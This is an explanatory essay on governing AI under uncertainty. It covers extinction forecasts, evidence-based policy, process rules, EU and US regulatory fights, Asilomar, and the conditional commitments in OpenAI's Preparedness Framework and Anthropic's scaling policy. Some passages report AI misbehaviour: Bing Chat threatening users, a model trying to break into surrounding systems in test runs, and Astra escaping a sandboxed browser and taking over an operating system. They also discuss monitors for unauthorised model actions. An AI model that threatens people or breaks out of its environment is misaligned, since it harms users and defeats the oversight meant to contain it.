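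- *Past cases.* An insurer estimates one driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- *A theory.* Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can extrapolate how often large ones occur, and physics supplies a rough estimate of the size that would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
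- *Personal judgment.* In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts spent months trying to persuade each other. The experts' median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 per cent. An expert at the 75th percentile and a forecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is almost no guide to how far to trust their forecasts of rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, and a second, G, who is equally good but never gives any event a chance below a floor, ε, of 1 per cent. The two differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true chance is below the floor, so G's average score is worse by only about ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two common scoring rules. Chance variation in an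 average over *N* events shrinks as 1/√*N*, so telling F and G apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

These enormous numbers depend on scoring F and G on different events and averaging over all of them. A more direct test needs far fewer events. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance, about three should happen, and the chance that none will is only about 5 per cent. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a habit of overestimating rare events. The lack of a reference class is the better argument, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to extinction by AI.

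Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under logarithmic scoring, forecasters also receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster does best to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there may be biases in the other direction, but they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

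Yet the same essay predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate this risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it either. Governments can also make informed decisions without probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, but recommends other methods of handling uncertainty.

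Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt measures that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, including transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against attacks of every kind. They oppose more drastic intervention in a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, quotes their description of such intervention as tending to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government.

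### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review written by experts from many countries and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the choice between acting early and waiting the *evidence dilemma*. According to the 2026 edition, AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

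The dilemma is harder for AI than for a drug such as thalidomide, which stayed the same while doctors studied it. A careful study of an AI model may take a year, and by then its developer may have replaced the model.

The dilemma does not apply to every risk. The 2025 edition listed harms that AI was already causing: scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased or unreliable output, and privacy violations. It found partial evidence for large effects on employment, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Someone who wants to delay rules against the harms already occurring needs a reason other than missing evidence, perhaps that existing law is sufficient or that the proposed rule would not work.

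Conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk would be the catastrophe itself. Transformer made this point about Senate Bill 1047 and added that if legislators started work on a law only when a worrying ability appeared, they might need another 24 months to pass it. People who accept this but still want evidence before acting have to look for evidence that comes before the harm, such as a test result showing that a model can help an amateur make a weapon.

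### How the available evidence misleads

Casper and colleagues make a different objection, to the evidence governments happen to have rather than to evidence in general. They argue that this evidence is a biased sample, so a government that acts only on it will systematically neglect some risks.

AI companies hold some of the missing evidence. Users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, released in February 2023, found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes, though other developers could have used one. AI companies in general have also become more secretive. Before 2020, they commonly released the code and methods behind their leading systems.

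Other evidence is missing because some harms are hard to measure. A developer can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about an ethnic group, and can train it not to. Models trained this way still make subtler associations between groups and particular qualities, which simple tests don't detect. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic comparison in which many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked models' general capability.

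A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes had made it easier to discount warnings about the final launch.

The remaining biases come from who does the research and who pays for it. Most AI researchers come from a few countries, so they may overlook harms elsewhere, such as bias by caste in India. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers published between 2008 and 2019 found that they overwhelmingly put performance ahead of users' rights and ethical principles. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) reports that only 2 per cent of the papers mentioned any possible negative effect. She also cites a study of several prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

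These biases mostly lead researchers to understate the harm, while the ones that Narayanan and Kapoor describe lead forecasters to overstate it. Both can be true because Casper and colleagues are discussing measurements of present systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing guesses about future ones. A legislator could reasonably distrust both, but more measurement by people whom the companies do not pay would improve the evidence about present systems, and no such remedy exists for guesses about future ones.

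### Manufactured doubt

Calls for more evidence have also been made in bad faith. By the early 1950s, medical studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the American cigarette companies published a newspaper advertisement that disputed the proof and promised to pay for research. Over the following decades they financed scientists whose work kept the question open. In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson, one of these companies, wrote "Doubt is our product" to describe the strategy.

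Congress also wrote the delay into law. In 1965 it required a mild warning on cigarette packets, but it forbade the states to require a stronger one and barred any requirement for health warnings in cigarette advertisements until July 1969. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the company's campaign of denial, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

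Oil companies followed a similar course. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

Casper and colleagues show how familiar the language has become by printing three unlabelled quotations and asking readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third is from the letter about AI that the members of Congress sent to Newsom.

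The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong. By the time the doctor testified in 1965, the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the industry was asking for evidence that existed. In 2024 nobody had evidence of a mass-casualty attack carried out with an advanced AI model, as the letter accurately stated. Hiscott concedes that the cases also differ because some heads of AI companies publicly stress the dangers of their own products. She mentions the cynical explanation that they want regulators to depend on them for advice.

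A better way to tell an honest request for evidence from a delaying tactic is to ask what evidence would be enough and whether the person asking will help get it. The cigarette companies failed both tests. Bommasani and his co-authors did better. They asked for disclosure that would have produced evidence, but they never said how much evidence would justify a binding rule.

Casper and colleagues also accused five of the seventeen co-authors of hiding conflicts of interest by not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five were Meta's vice-president for AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. In October 2024, shortly after publication, the seventeen had added a disclaimer that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues acknowledged the disclaimer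 but objected that it still did not name the affiliations.

In July 2025 the group, with several new members, published a longer version of its argument that listed such ties person by person. The group conceded that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold back policy on documented harms, and that fossil-fuel companies had misled the public despite forecasts of severe damage in their own internal reports. They cited Casper and colleagues among their sources. To avoid repeating these failures, they wrote, policy needs evidence that is actionable as well as credible, and they again recommended a focus on marginal risk. Because much of the key information about AI stays inside the companies, the group also wanted governments to require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, especially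 to the public.

### Rules that produce evidence

The two groups could move this close together because "regulation" covers very different things. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules, because those rules bring in the missing knowledge.

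They propose fifteen objectives of this kind. The table shows how far they judged the European Union and the US federal government to have met each one by February 2025.

| Objective | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute that studies AI risks | Yes | Yes |
| Registration of frontier (most advanced) models | Yes | Proposed in part |
| Description of a model's intended uses and scale | Yes | No |
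| Internal risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments by independent third parties | Partly | No |
| Plans to reduce risks to society | Yes | No |
| Reports on use and effects after release | Yes | No |
| Documentation of security measures | Yes | No |
| Documentation of computing resources | Partly | Proposed in part |
| Documentation of shutdown procedures | Partly | No |
| Access to these documents for the public and regulators | Partly | No |
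| Power of courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' | No | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Partly | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | No |

Most of the objectives concern documents, because companies otherwise have a reason not to record dangers. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a defect may later be shown to a jury. A duty to keep records means companies can no longer protect themselves by writing nothing down, and outside scrutiny gives them a reason to have good practices to record.

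Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the paperwork would be burdensome, and they reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that it would do so only by persuading legislators, and that a democracy does not need to be protected from information.

The second answer is stronger than the first. Casper and colleagues call the cost of a registration rule "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration alone. It is less plausible for independent audits, or for a company that has to file different forms with many governments. Process rules also work best on risks that somebody has already identified. An assessment of biological and cyber risks will not reveal a danger nobody has thought to look for, although incident reports might.

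### Europe's postponement

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are largely process rules. Providers have to assess risks, keep technical documents and logs, and arrange for human oversight. In 2026 the European Union postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

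The Commission's main reason for the deferral was that companies did not yet know how to comply. It had asked the European standards bodies in 2023 to translate the Act's general requirements into technical standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Some member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law. The deferral has an end date and names the people who are to use the time. But they are to use it to learn how to follow the rules, and nobody expects the extra months to show whether the systems are harmful.

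The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Legislators preferred fixed dates. These give companies certainty, but they separate the delay from its purpose, which was to wait for the standards and guidance. The duties will not start sooner if the standards arrive early, and the same reason could be used to justify another postponement if they are late again.

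During the delay, job applicants whom a program rejects have less protection, and regulators receive fewer documents. The Commission is supposed to review the list of high-risk uses every year. Those reviews would be a good time to test Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about that category, but the Commission will have less information to work with. But the European Union amended the Act within two years of its entry into force, so early rules are evidently not always as hard to change as their critics fear, at least when the change is a delay that industry wants.

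### Attempts to suspend American state laws

In the United States the main dispute is over whether the federal government should stop the states from regulating AI. Republicans in Congress first proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republican lawmakers tried again in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were considered "onerous".

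Supporters of overriding state AI laws argue mainly that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. They have seldom argued that too little is known to regulate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. He cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but more than nine-tenths of this is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the CCIA's own assumptions, and people who demand a high standard of evidence for AI's risks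 should hold this estimate to the same standard.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill in the House of Representatives for a shorter suspension. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

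The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar the states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are process rules as Casper and colleagues use the term, though the bill calls them substantive. The bill would at least put federal duties in their place, whereas the ten-year moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them.

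The White House has opposed rules of this kind even when only one state proposed them. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent. A state that required such reports would have supplied evidence to everyone else, including federal legislators, with little effort on their part. Fiefia had this in mind when he called the states "laboratories of democracy".

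By early December 2026 no federal statute had suspended the states' AI laws. The main attempts since the executive order had been a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pressure may still have had some effect, since Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than its own provisions, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

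As reported, none of these proposals assigns anyone to study AI while the states wait. The three-year draft at least had an end date. A suspension without one would rely on Congress to act eventually, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, give reasons to doubt that it would. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended that people be able to see and correct the records kept on them. Congress applied the idea to federal agencies the next year but left out private companies, and it has since passed only narrow privacy laws, usually for one industry or after one scandal. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records because a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

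The federal government has also intervened in AI, even without an AI statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider such regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. Companies that want Congress to wait so that they can avoid burdensome rules may face unpredictable ones instead.

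## The case for provisional decisions that can be revised

A technology left alone may become hard to change, and an early rule may too. Supporters of provisional decisions therefore look for the option that will be easiest to correct.

### Collingridge's criteria

Collingridge thought it hopeless to prove in advance that a decision about a new technology was right. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists cannot prove their theories but make progress by finding their errors. A decision made in ignorance will probably contain errors too, so Collingridge judged such decisions by how people would fare once they discovered the errors. Genus and Stirling describe his criteria, which are easiest to follow with an example from electricity supply, one of the fields he studied.

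Suppose a country expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It could order one large power station for 3 billion, or build ten small ones, one a year, for 400 million each.

- *Errors should come to light quickly.* With small stations, planners can compare demand with the forecast every year before they order the next one. With the large station, they have spent most of the money before they find out. Somebody has to pay for this monitoring, and Collingridge wanted it to continue even after a technology had become entrenched.
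- *Errors should cost little while they last.* He called a decision insensitive to error if people could discover and remedy a mistake soon, and if the mistake would "make little difference to the final pay-off".
- *The remedy should be cheap.* He called its price the "control cost". When nobody knows this price in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon them.
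- *The remedy should work soon.* Long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure all slow it down. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle.
- *Other options should stay available.* A country with several kinds of power station can manage without any one of them.

Flexibility usually costs money. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost 4 billion, which is 1 billion more than the large one. If demand grows only half as much as expected, the country can stop after five small stations, having spent 2 billion instead of 3 billion. The small stations are the better choice only if the chance of that error is above 50 per cent. If they cost 350 million each instead of 400 million, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent. Collingridge's advice is strongest where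 the extra cost is small or planners have good reason to distrust the forecast.

Monitoring can also miss an error when the decision's own effects hide it. Collingridge described how energy planners who feared shortages forecast high growth in demand and built enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra electricity, which made the forecast look correct. He called this the *hedging circle*, in which planners never find out that the country could have managed with less electricity.

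Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying who should correct mistakes. He did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how they could influence a decision against more powerful interests. He wanted different groups to share power, each with a veto, but a group that profits from an error could use its veto to block the correction. He also advised people to avoid any decision they could not take in small steps, which is hard advice to follow when a rival has already taken the large step.

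### Recombinant DNA

Biologists provided the best-known model of a provisional decision in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues feared that the technique might make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give harmless microbes genes that cause cancer. In July 1974 they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. Most scientists complied, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology.

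In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should follow the halt. They agreed on rules that became stricter as the risk increased. Experiments that seemed safe could go ahead with ordinary laboratory precautions. Riskier ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists were to hold off on the most dangerous ones for now. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, based its official guidelines on these recommendations.

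The arrangement met most of Collingridge's criteria. Scientists had invested little in the new technique, so a pause disrupted little of their work, and the NIH could change its guidelines without asking Congress. The NIH also funded tests of the danger. In one set, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, and hardly any of the mice became infected. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest category. Early rules therefore do not always become entrenched, since the NIH loosened its own within a few years.

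The main criticism of Asilomar is that the scientists set its scope themselves. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Most of the people judging the risk also wanted to do the experiments.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not accept the result as final. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the research on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines. A citizens' board then met twice a week throughout the autumn, and the city threatened to ban the research completely if it could not agree on rules. The board asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the city council adopted an ordinance in February 1977. Issues in Science and Technology credits this process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become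 a centre of biotechnology. The city might have become one anyway because it had Harvard and MIT, but the stricter rules evidently did not prevent it.

Asilomar is an imperfect model for AI. The NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its rules, but the leading AI developers are privately funded. *Social Control of Technological Risks* ranks risks from scientific research as easier to manage than risks from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. A halt can also alert rivals. When American journals began to hold back papers on nuclear fission after 1939, Soviet physicists noticed the gap, took it as confirmation that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed their government to act.

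### How a conditional commitment works

The scientists at Asilomar could estimate the risk of an experiment before anyone performed it, but AI developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Several developers have therefore made *conditional commitments*, which are promises to take a stated measure if their tests find a stated sign. Such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about the danger, since someone who thinks the sign will never appear expects never to have to take the measure.

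Such a commitment needs four parts, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates with its rule for cyberattacks.

1. *The sign.* OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.
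2. *The measurement.* OpenAI's staff test models during development and before release, and try to draw out everything a model can do.
3. *The promised measure.* At the Critical level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
4. *The enforcer.* A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

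OpenAI tracks only dangers that it considers plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. By severe it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Collingridge's advice to find errors and correct them does not work for harms that happen all at once. For these, the warning has to come before the harm, for example from a model's performance in a test.

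A commitment to revise a decision when a warning sign appears can fail because nobody notices the sign or because nobody acts on it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) gives an example of each. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, stopped about a tenth of the early internet within a day, and no agency was monitoring for anything like it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists had broadly agreed that nobody should create such babies yet, but no binding rule stopped him.

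The sign also has to appear early enough for people to prepare. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally wanted its tests to leave enough margin that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted after a year that it could not confidently predict how much margin its tests provided. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded by making the policy more flexible and doubling the interval between tests to six months.

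### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's pledge to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to any case in which another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

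Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument explains why a company would want an exception, but Anthropic already had such an exception.

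Williams and Freund report another reason, which explains more. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced heavy costs, and perhaps a pause, if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare this. A severe required response can therefore make the measurement less reliable, at least when the same company is responsible for both.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, and every three to six months it reports on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It keeps its existing safeguards but has moved some stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

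Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. It promises no delay in the situation that worries it, where several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but other people cannot rely on that as they could on a promise.

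In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of abandoning commitments under competitive pressure, and he later wrote that many people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had already answered such complaints in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that an earlier description of such commitments used the phrase "if needed, we will delay", which would be an odd way to say that a company would delay only if its rivals did.

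The timing supports the critics to some extent. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the resulting risks. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped that obligation. Anthropic therefore rewrote a conditional commitment when it could no longer be sure that the condition was unmet. This doesn't establish a motive, and between the two dates Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model.

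Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". In April, Anthropic made a small improvement on the second point by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

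### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI has had to apply its written conditional commitment. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's staff had reached this conclusion only the night before. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing continued under those controls, and that OpenAI planned to revise the framework.

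OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model, now known as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. In tests it had broken out of a well-protected web browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, taken full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI declared its safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement.

OpenAI gave several reasons. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test with extremely hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors to stop unauthorised actions, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most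 powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI acted quickly on the sign and accepted real burdens, including monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitored. But it never halted all development of Astra. For three and a half weeks it described the Critical level as possible, and when it confirmed the level it also declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI arguably kept its promise, which was to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, it wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. *Path to Astra* requires the safeguards to cover misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model, but it sets no pass mark, such as the share of attacks they must stop. Astra still complied with about one in twelve requests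 in the refusal test, and the public had to trust OpenAI's judgment that its other safeguards would catch enough of those.

### Why promises weaken as the sign approaches

A company can easily promise to stop at a distant threshold. By the time it gets there, it has paid to train the model, customers are waiting, and competitors may be close behind. This entrenchment within a single company makes the promise hardest to keep just when it begins to matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, claimed after Anthropic revised its policy that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of a LessWrong post on the change reasonably asked where he had called it that before the revision.

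Both companies left the decision with people who would lose by stopping. Supporters of such policies saw this weakness early. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that the policies would probably reduce risk by making protective measures urgent, but that they could not replace regulation, partly because some developers would never adopt them voluntarily.

California's Senate Bill 53 provides limited outside enforcement. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the law may not cover the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

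Legislators can instead write the sign into law and let a regulator adjust it. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, recommend binding minimum standards that governments revise as they learn. The European Union's AI Act identifies the most powerful general-purpose models by the amount of computation used in training. The Act lets the Commission amend this threshold, although Reuel and Undheim complain that it has no provision for doing so. They accept that adaptable rules have drawbacks, including uncertainty about what the law requires and the danger that industry captures the regulator. The power to tighten a threshold when tests reveal a danger also lets an official loosen it when companies complain.

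### Sorting one release into parts

A developer or regulator can approve some ways of releasing a model and reject others. Suppose a company is considering three ways to release a model with strong cyber abilities. It could offer *hosted access*, in which users send requests to the model on the company's computers. It could give a few vetted testers hosted access with fewer restrictions. Or it could publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

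| Part of the release | Can the company withdraw it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access | Yes, within hours | Damage already done, and customers who depended on the service |
| Fewer restrictions for vetted testers | Yes, for each tester separately | Flaws that testers have found and attack methods they have learned |
| Published weights | No | Every copy, including those from which users have removed the safeguards |

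The difference affects how sure the company should be before it acts. Let *B* be the benefit of a release if the model is safe and *L* the loss if it is dangerous, and assume that a dangerous model brings no benefit. The release is worthwhile on average if the probability of danger, *p*, satisfies

*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Suppose that *B* is 100 million and that a dangerous model would do 50 million in damage each month. If the company needs two months to notice the damage and withdraw hosted access, *L* is 100 million, and it can accept up to a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If it publishes the weights and the damage continues for five years, *L* is 3 billion, and the limit falls to about 3 per cent. Even if publication tripled the benefit, the limit would be only about 9 per cent. The same evidence of safety may therefore justify hosted access but not publication.

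Hosted access loses this advantage if the harm is immediate. If a dangerous model could do 10 billion in damage on its first day, the limit would be about 1 per cent no matter how quickly the company could switch it off. Hosted access is also reversible only as long as nobody steals the weights, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one. The case for a hosted release therefore has to include protection against theft.

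Irreversibility has advantages for users. When the US government made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in June 2026, customers had no copies to fall back on. If the weights had been published, people who had downloaded them could have kept working, and independent researchers could have kept studying the models. These benefits belong in *B*, and for a model with modest abilities they may well outweigh the danger.

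A company could begin with hosted access and publish the weights later if nothing went wrong. But the hosted model would have refusals, monitors and account checks that people who download the weights can remove or ignore. Before publication, the company would also have to test the model without these safeguards, and test versions that skilled outsiders had retrained to cause harm.

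## Whether waiting brings the needed knowledge in time

A company that offers hosted access to a model before publishing its weights is counting on learning something in the meantime, as is a legislature that shelves a bill until more is known. Whether they learn it in time depends on where the knowledge comes from. *Learning by waiting* means learning about a technology's effects through time and study, whether or not anyone is using it. *Learning by use* means learning what can only be found out by using the technology at scale. Since 2023, economists have built several mathematical models of how fast a society should adopt AI. Their advice ranges from decades of delay to immediate adoption, largely because they make different assumptions about which kind of learning to expect.

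### What an open choice is worth

The models build on a result from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits favours irreversible decisions too often. This comparison leaves out *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a government could drain a marsh and earn 10 million from farming it in each of two periods. There is a 30 per cent chance that a plant in the marsh will yield a drug worth 50 million in the second period, and otherwise the marsh is worth nothing. Draining it now brings in 20 million. Never draining it brings in 15 million on average, so draining looks better. But the government could also wait until it knows about the plant, then drain the marsh if the plant is useless and keep it if the plant is valuable. On average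 this is worth

0.7 × 10 million + 0.3 × 50 million = 22 million

Waiting is therefore the best choice. The chance to decide after learning the facts adds 7 million, the option value, to the 15 million that the undrained marsh would otherwise be worth.

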